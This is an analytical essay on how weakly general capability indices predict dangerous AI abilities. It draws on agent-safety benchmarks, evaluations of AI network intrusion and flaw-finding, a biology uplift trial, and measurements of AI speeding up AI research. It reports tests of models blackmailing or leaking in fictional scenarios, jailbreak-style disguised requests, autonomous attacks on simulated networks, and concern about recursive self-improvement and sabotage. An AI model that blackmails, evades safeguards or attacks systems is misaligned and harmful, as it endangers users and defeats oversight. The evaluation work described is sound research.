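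Safety on this test correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with a model's general rating on LMArena, where people vote between anonymous answers. Small changes in the situation mattered much more. OpenAI's o4-mini had a propensity score of 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had harmless-sounding names, even though the tools did the same things and came with the same warnings. A single propensity score can therefore be misleading, whatever its correlation with capability.

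A model may also seem safe because it is incompetent. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight models that operate smartphones on 700 risky moments, such as a subscription page that appears when the user has only asked for a song. The model can take a safe action (asking the user first), take an unsafe one (paying), or do nothing relevant. The main analysis used the 684 cases that a program could score. Results for four of the models show how different the same harmless outcome can be:

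| Model | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Took a relevant action at a risky moment | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 65.8% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 50.7% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 28.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM did no harm in 90.5% of cases, but it made a safe choice in only 19%, and mostly it did nothing useful. Across the eight models, success on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action and at 0.24 with choosing safely among relevant actions. When the researchers removed the screenshots in a subset of cases, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% because the models could no longer see the screen.

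Greater skill can make a model like MobileAgent more harmful even if its judgement stays the same. MobileAgent took the unsafe action in about 35% of cases. If it became as good as Gemini at finding the right button but made the same choices, that share would rise to about 50%.

Eight models are too few to establish that capability and safe choices are unrelated. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.24 runs from about −0.56 to 0.81. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a small sample can mislead. In the study's first seven models, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

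Wang and colleagues also compared exam-style knowledge, measured with MMLU and GPQA, with several kinds of behaviour. They started with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and later added more. The table gives the rank correlations, with the number of models in brackets.

| Behaviour | First set of models | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Completing multi-step retail tasks | 0.60 (20) | not repeated |
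| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Refusing harmful requests disguised to get past safety training | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

A model's knowledge predicted fairly well whether it could do a job. Knowledge was less closely related to safe behaviour, and the relationship varied with the behaviour measured and the models included, although the changes between the two sets of models were small enough to be chance. The developer seems to matter more. Among models from companies with at least three in the study, differences between companies accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half in refusing disguised requests. We would expect this if safety depends on the work a company puts into it.

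*FUSE* (2026) tested twelve models on biology and chemistry. Those with more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at resisting harmful requests (a correlation of 0.56), but the harmful answers they did give tended to be more severe (0.47). With twelve models, a correlation must reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, so neither result is firm. If both are real, more knowledgeable models would fail less often but do more damage when they failed, and an average safety score could hide this change.

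### Why a high correlation does not locate a threshold

Suppose that a general index had a correlation of 0.9 with some dangerous ability. It would account for 81% of the variance in that ability, which sounds like plenty. But variance is in squared units. The standard deviation that remains among models with the same index score is

remaining spread = √(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>) × total spread

where *r* is the correlation. At 0.9, the remaining spread is still 44% of the total. Real predictions have similar errors. When Zhu predicted scores on the tests of paid or multi-step work from the average of a model's other scores, the typical error was 47% of a standard deviation.

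The table shows how far the index rises as the chance that a model has crossed the danger threshold goes from 5% to 95%. It assumes that index scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among the models of interest, that the best models gain 14 points a year, and that the scatter around the trend follows a bell curve.

| Correlation | Remaining spread | Rise in the index | Time at 14 points a year |
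|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 57 points | 4 years |
| 0.7 | 71% | 34 points | 2.4 years |
| 0.9 | 44% | 16 points | 14 months |
| 0.99 | 14% | 5 points | 4 months |

Even at 0.9, a developer relying on the index would be unsure for more than a year whether its models had crossed the danger threshold. The risk might rise steeply over a few months during that time.

The table also depends on knowing the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. The correlation between the index and the ability can't be used to find that level, because it would be the same whether danger began at the level of today's best model or far beyond it.

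A correlation also doesn't show what happens beyond the models already tested. Suppose five models have index scores of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170, and succeed at an attack 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 95% of the time. The rank correlation is 1, because each model is better than the last on both measures. The first four models alone also have a perfect correlation, but a straight line through their results would predict a success rate of only 0.5% for the fifth.

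## Cyberattack and biological weapons as test cases

Researchers have tested AI models heavily for two dangerous capabilities, hacking and helping people make biological weapons. We can therefore compare what people would have expected from general scores with the results of specialised tests and with what happened outside the tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public. It gave access only through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Fortune (2026) names Apple, Google and Microsoft among the programme's partners, and reports that about 40 other organisations responsible for critical software also got access. According to a statement Willison quotes on his blog, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system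 and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare before such abilities spread.

Mythos Preview seemed much less unusual in general ability. Willison described it as similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Few people outside Project Glasswing could test it, but a later model, Claude Fable 5, gives a rough idea of where it stood on the ECI. Fable 5, from June, scores 161, and the trend from GPT-5 would have reached about 159 by April 2026. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, it was less than two points, or about six weeks, ahead of the general trend. It may have been better or worse.

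In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion without using that comparison. He thought Mythos was roughly on trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. However, he counted the renewed ability to make models larger as a break in the trend. He also thought the model's hacking abilities had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary".

### Breaking in and finding flaws

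Hacking tests showed a much bigger change. The UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used security puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

AISI also gave the model simulated company networks to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The average number of steps completed rose moderately, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 never finished the task, while Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. When a task has many steps, the completion rate can jump like this even if a model improves gradually at each step.

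AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table shows how many attempts succeeded on The Last Ones and on a second network, Cooling Tower.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
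| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may be closer than they look. The networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because the model started with network access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off a security alert had no consequences.

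Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had argued that the two models were equally good at hacking, and that Anthropic was exaggerating because GPT-5.5 had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

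Most of those tests measure exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI had no test of finding flaws that was still hard enough, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had recorded. In April the number was 2.4 times the 2025 level, and in May it was 3.6 times. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on using them.

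There is some evidence that other AI models would have found some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. The security startup AISLE says that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used other AI tools before they got access to Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, thought the model was as good as an elite security researcher. Epoch AI concluded that the model was probably better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That could still save defenders a lot of time, since people have to check what the model finds.

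I think the case is good evidence that exploitation ability can move well away from the general trend, but weaker evidence that hacking ability as a whole rose suddenly.

### Hacking trends since then

Until Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, AI models had improved at hacking at about the same pace as at other software work. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a slightly slower pace from Lyptus Research, with a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated from METR's data that the equivalent figure for software tasks was 4.2 months.

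Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, but AISI's tests couldn't show how far above. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had limited how much text the model could process. As a result, AISI couldn't tell in May whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's next results showed another large step. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planned route in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Sol is only about four points behind GPT-6 Astra on the ECI, or less than four months of progress at the usual rate. On this one network, the success rate rose from zero to 100% over roughly the same distance as in the invented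 attack with the steep risk curve.

A gap of four ECI points may not usually make such a difference, because Sol and Astra may differ more in hacking than in general ability, and a single network gives a steeper curve than a varied set of targets would. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but that nobody was watching the network and a setup error had given the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, whereas the public gets a more restricted product. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would at first limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

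### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks did not jump when Mythos Preview appeared. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but attacks had not yet risen comparably. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected one soon.

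Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, notes that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities a typical attacker would have lacked. The tools made attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent. In the formula for expected harm, this mainly increases the number of attempts. Neither a general index nor a test of the hardest hacking skills would measure that number directly, because it depends on how many criminals adopt tools that already work.

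The NCSC partly blames cheap, capable open models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 with public weights, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. If the newer gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and early November. Restricting access to Mythos Preview would then have given defenders only about four to seven months to fix their software.

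On December 1, the NCSC called for a response to the latest models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The attacks it had described a week earlier still relied on familiar weaknesses, so the step change in the best models' capabilities had not yet produced a similar change in attackers' behavior.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

A single discovery can matter more than a model's average performance. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone found them.

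The companies had already told the US government. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods that rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they have not named the algorithms or said whether they found the same weaknesses.

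Without those details, outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. An attack can be a major advance for cryptographers and still be useless to a criminal. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people use, but that alone doesn't show how practical an attack would be.

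A general index is poorly suited to predicting such discoveries because it averages over many problems, while a discovery needs only one success. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a certain weakness each time it tries. It would almost certainly score zero on a test with a few attempts, but would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts. A better model with a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably still score zero on the test, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. Repeated attempts are only useful if someone can easily recognise the successful one among thousands of failures. Anyone can verify a complete break of a cipher by checking whether it recovers the key, but a speed-up of an attack that would still take centuries to run is much harder to verify.

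The consequences are also unusually broad, because a flaw in a common cryptographic method threatens every system that relies on it, and all of them have to switch to another method. When a flaw is in a single program, it threatens that program's users, and the maker can usually fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI found these weaknesses because they specifically test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and tracking the ECI would not have revealed them.

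### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In biology, the early warnings came from written tests. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Someone who relied on such scores, or on the steady rise in general ability, might have expected chatbots to make novices competent in the laboratory.

AI models do help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of difficult problems to 57 people without real experience in biology. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per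 question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

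The participants worked on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With a 6.6% success rate without AI, the true rate with AI could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

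The trial was too small for a task this hard, so it didn't establish that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given how few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

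Even so, the results differ sharply from those of the written tests. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Whether hands or advice were the problem

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people gain by doing rather than reading. If so, better chatbots might make little difference for a long time.

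Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, 60 people with AI got far enough to request materials. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

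If all 60 had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who plan well may also be better in the laboratory. But it shows how a model could become much more useful if it stopped making one kind of mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

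The cell culture results are also evidence against relying on tacit knowledge for protection. More than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

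This evidence does not show how much uplift current models give. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last weeks of the trial, and the best model now scores 24 ECI points higher. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as future work. New written tests are becoming more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments, which in practice often fail or give ambiguous results. The tasks do not require a model to teach anyone hands-on skills such as pipetting.

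Greater uplift would also raise the risk less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is one of the few attempts to link a measured uplift to a risk, though it rests entirely on judgement. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

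### Anthropic's judgements in autumn 2026

Anthropic had to decide about its new models without such a trial. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the second judgement in a post on the new models, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden change in advance.

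The first judgement does not necessarily conflict with the trial, which tested models more than a year older and whose interval does not rule out a substantial benefit. Anthropic may also have been cautious, as it was with Claude Opus 4. The trial provides little evidence about novel weapons because it measured whether novices could carry out established techniques, whereas the threshold for novel weapons concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist on an expert team.

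### Fast and slow feedback

Hacking attempts can be far quicker and cheaper than laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At that pace, one copy of the model could make about 250 attempts in the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, for roughly $13,000. Many copies could also work at once. Each participant in the trial had at most 156 hours in the laboratory.

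Quick checks also help developers train models. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI systems can generate huge numbers of possible solutions in mathematics and programming and check them at almost no cost, while each test in biomedical research is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers now use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. I therefore expect hacking ability to keep rising faster than the ability to guide laboratory work, even if the general index measures neither very well.

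Both subjects, however, include some fast steps and some slow ones. Someone can choose pieces of DNA on a computer and check the choice before touching any equipment. Models could improve at steps like this as quickly as they did at programming. Parts of hacking are slow, too. An attacker may not get a second try after a real security team notices the first, and defenders need time to install fixes or replace their cryptography.

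Fast feedback helps evaluators as well as attackers. AISI could test Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, and AISI's tests became too easy within weeks. The biology trial ended in August 2025, its results came out in February 2026, and the explanation for some of the failures followed in November. Evaluators have trouble building hard enough hacking tests in time and getting biology results before the models are out of date.

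Two cases are enough to show that danger doesn't follow a general capability index at a fixed distance. Exploitation ability exceeded the general trend, while models helped much less in the laboratory than expected from written tests. They can't show how often such gaps occur, and they are not a fair sample. People studied Mythos Preview closely because Anthropic had announced a leap, and companies don't make such announcements when a model's hacking ability is at the level predicted from the index.

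The absence of a catastrophe so far is also hard to interpret. Attackers may have needed time to adopt new models, restricted access and record numbers of fixes may have limited the harm, or the models may have been less dangerous than their test scores suggested. The attacks observed up to November 2026 are compatible with all three explanations, which have very different implications for how steep the risk curve is.

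## Automated AI research: a threshold on the rate of progress

A model that can do AI research is dangerous mainly because it speeds up the arrival of other models, whereas one that can break into hardened networks is dangerous because of what it can do to those networks. In the formula for the growth of risk, automated research affects how fast capability rises, while hacking ability affects the slope of the risk curve.

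Suppose the danger thresholds for two capabilities lie 14 index points apart. At 14 points a year, models reach the higher threshold a year after the lower one. If AI doubles the pace of research, the gap shrinks to six months, although neither threshold has moved. Work on a safeguard that takes six months to build would then have to start when models are 14 points below the threshold instead of seven.

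Faster research can also be dangerous in itself. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic worries that an authoritarian state could build a self-reinforcing lead in AI, and that AI models with dangerous goals could end up doing much of the research.

### A simple feedback model

Suppose AI does all the work of improving AI software, on a fixed stock of chips. *Software quality* here means how much useful AI work the chips produce, so doubling it doubles the research done each month. Let *r* be the number of doublings of software quality per doubling of cumulative research effort (all the effort spent so far).

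Improvements get harder to find. To double software quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing the work is now twice as productive. Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives

time for the next doubling = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> × time for the last one

If the first doubling takes six months, the results for three values of *r* are very different:

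| *r* | Each doubling takes | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 15.5 years | 511 years |

With *r* at 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible, so the result means only that progress would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. With *r* at 1, software improves exponentially, which would look like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With *r* at 0.5, full automation produces a burst of progress that soon fades.

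The boundary at 1 resembles the one for self-replicating systems, where each copy must produce more than one other on average for the population to keep growing. Being just above or just below the boundary makes little difference at first. The first five doublings take 27 months with *r* at 1.1 and 35 months with *r* at 0.9.

Nobody knows whether *r* is above or below 1 for AI research. In 2025 Tom Davidson and a colleague at the research organisation Forethought put it at about 1.2, but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long, and at 3.6 it takes 39% less time. Epoch AI's older estimates for other kinds of software were slightly below 1 for a chess program and above 1 for computer vision. *r* could also fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

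### Compute and the work that AI can't do

AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as researchers to devise them. Suppose doubling the amount of research labour, with the same chips, multiplies useful research by only 2<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − *a*</sup> times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 0.5, even an *r* of 2 gives only steady progress, and an *r* of 1.2 makes each doubling take 26% longer than the last.

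That may be too pessimistic, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and companies keep buying chips. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. They got opposite answers from two reasonable versions of their model. When they measured compute relative to the size of the largest training runs, extra labour could hardly make up for a lack of compute. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about the largest models from small experiments.

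Work that AI can't do is another limit. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the original work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Making half of the work ten times faster makes the whole 1.8 times as fast, and even doing that half instantly would only double the overall speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that part took no time and AI did not speed up the other 74%, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since people also use AI in the work they lead themselves.

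Researchers can change what they do, though the formula assumes they can't. When programming takes little time, a team can run more experiments instead of spending a week choosing one. Thomas Kwa, whose model of researcher productivity others at METR dispute, uses code output to test for this. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and code couldn't replace any of that work, even instant coding could only double their code output. A larger increase would be evidence that code can partly replace other work, but it wouldn't show that the code was equally valuable. One example in the discussion of Kwa's model is a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

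### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its safety policy in 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. One part covered the ability to automate entry-level research, and the other covered a dramatic acceleration of progress. The current version, from July 2026, covers research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

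A model can meet the threshold by passing what could be called the *replacement test*, which requires that it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This is an ordinary capability threshold, though a very high one. A model that could replace every junior engineer but none of the people who choose the research direction would not pass.

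The *acceleration test* is more unusual because its threshold is a rate of progress, not an ability. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" at double each of two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, in a way that makes still greater acceleration likely if the trend continues.

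Anthropic illustrates doubling the rate of progress with *effective scale-up*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently software uses it. If each improves 3-fold in a normal year, the effective scale-up is 9-fold. A year at double that rate would match two normal years, for a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold scale-up, though twice the normal 9-fold, would equal only 1.3 years of normal progress.

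Making the researchers twice as productive wouldn't be enough either. Even if that doubled the rate of software progress, software would improve 9-fold in a year while computing power still grew 3-fold. Together that would be a 27-fold gain, equal to one and a half years of normal progress.

The attribution requirement exists because the rate of progress has doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI linked the earlier rise in the ECI's slope to reasoning models, not to automated research. Anthropic also uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, which prevents an ordinary year from looking dramatic next to a slow period.

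In July, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have slowed from 14 index points a year to 7 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 14. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the graph is still a straight line. Anthropic excludes this case because the forces slowing progress might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones still. It says this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

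Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. By the time it is met, Anthropic plans to have several measures in place, including ambitious security projects and a central log of all critical AI development activity. AI systems would search the log for signs of sabotage or misuse. Anthropic promises to delay development only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

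### METR's assessment

METR tried to measure the acceleration from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent August 12 to October 29, 2026, at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

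METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal general index. METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as random error.

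Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. If other developers instead tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, 1.4 may be too low.

Public releases alone, however, are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate of progress, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Unreleased models make that explanation harder to believe, because recent internal models raise Anthropic's estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the earlier system card for one of its Haiku models. People who can test unreleased models are therefore best placed to see a change in slope.

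METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in the August risk report, likewise attributed the jump at Mythos Preview to something other than AI assistance. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times the baseline.

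AI had not reached this point by working alone. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the dispute about compute, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

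METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sensible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help rivals do it. But the redactions mean that the public sees the conclusion and one index, while METR's confidence rests largely on other evidence. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

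METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong in a particular direction, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they would if the data were published.

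### The dispute over the crossing

Anthropic and METR had disagreed about this threshold since the spring. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the number of people surveyed, the coarseness of the questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

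That possibility was the main issue by August. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of July 15, a week after the revised threshold took effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and systems, and that Anthropic believed AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its speed.

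METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

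METR was right about the wording, because a reader told that the figure was below 2 could easily have imagined 1.3. If the baseline is 14 points a year, a factor of 1.97 means 27.6 points and a factor of 2 means 28, a difference too small for any index of this kind to detect.

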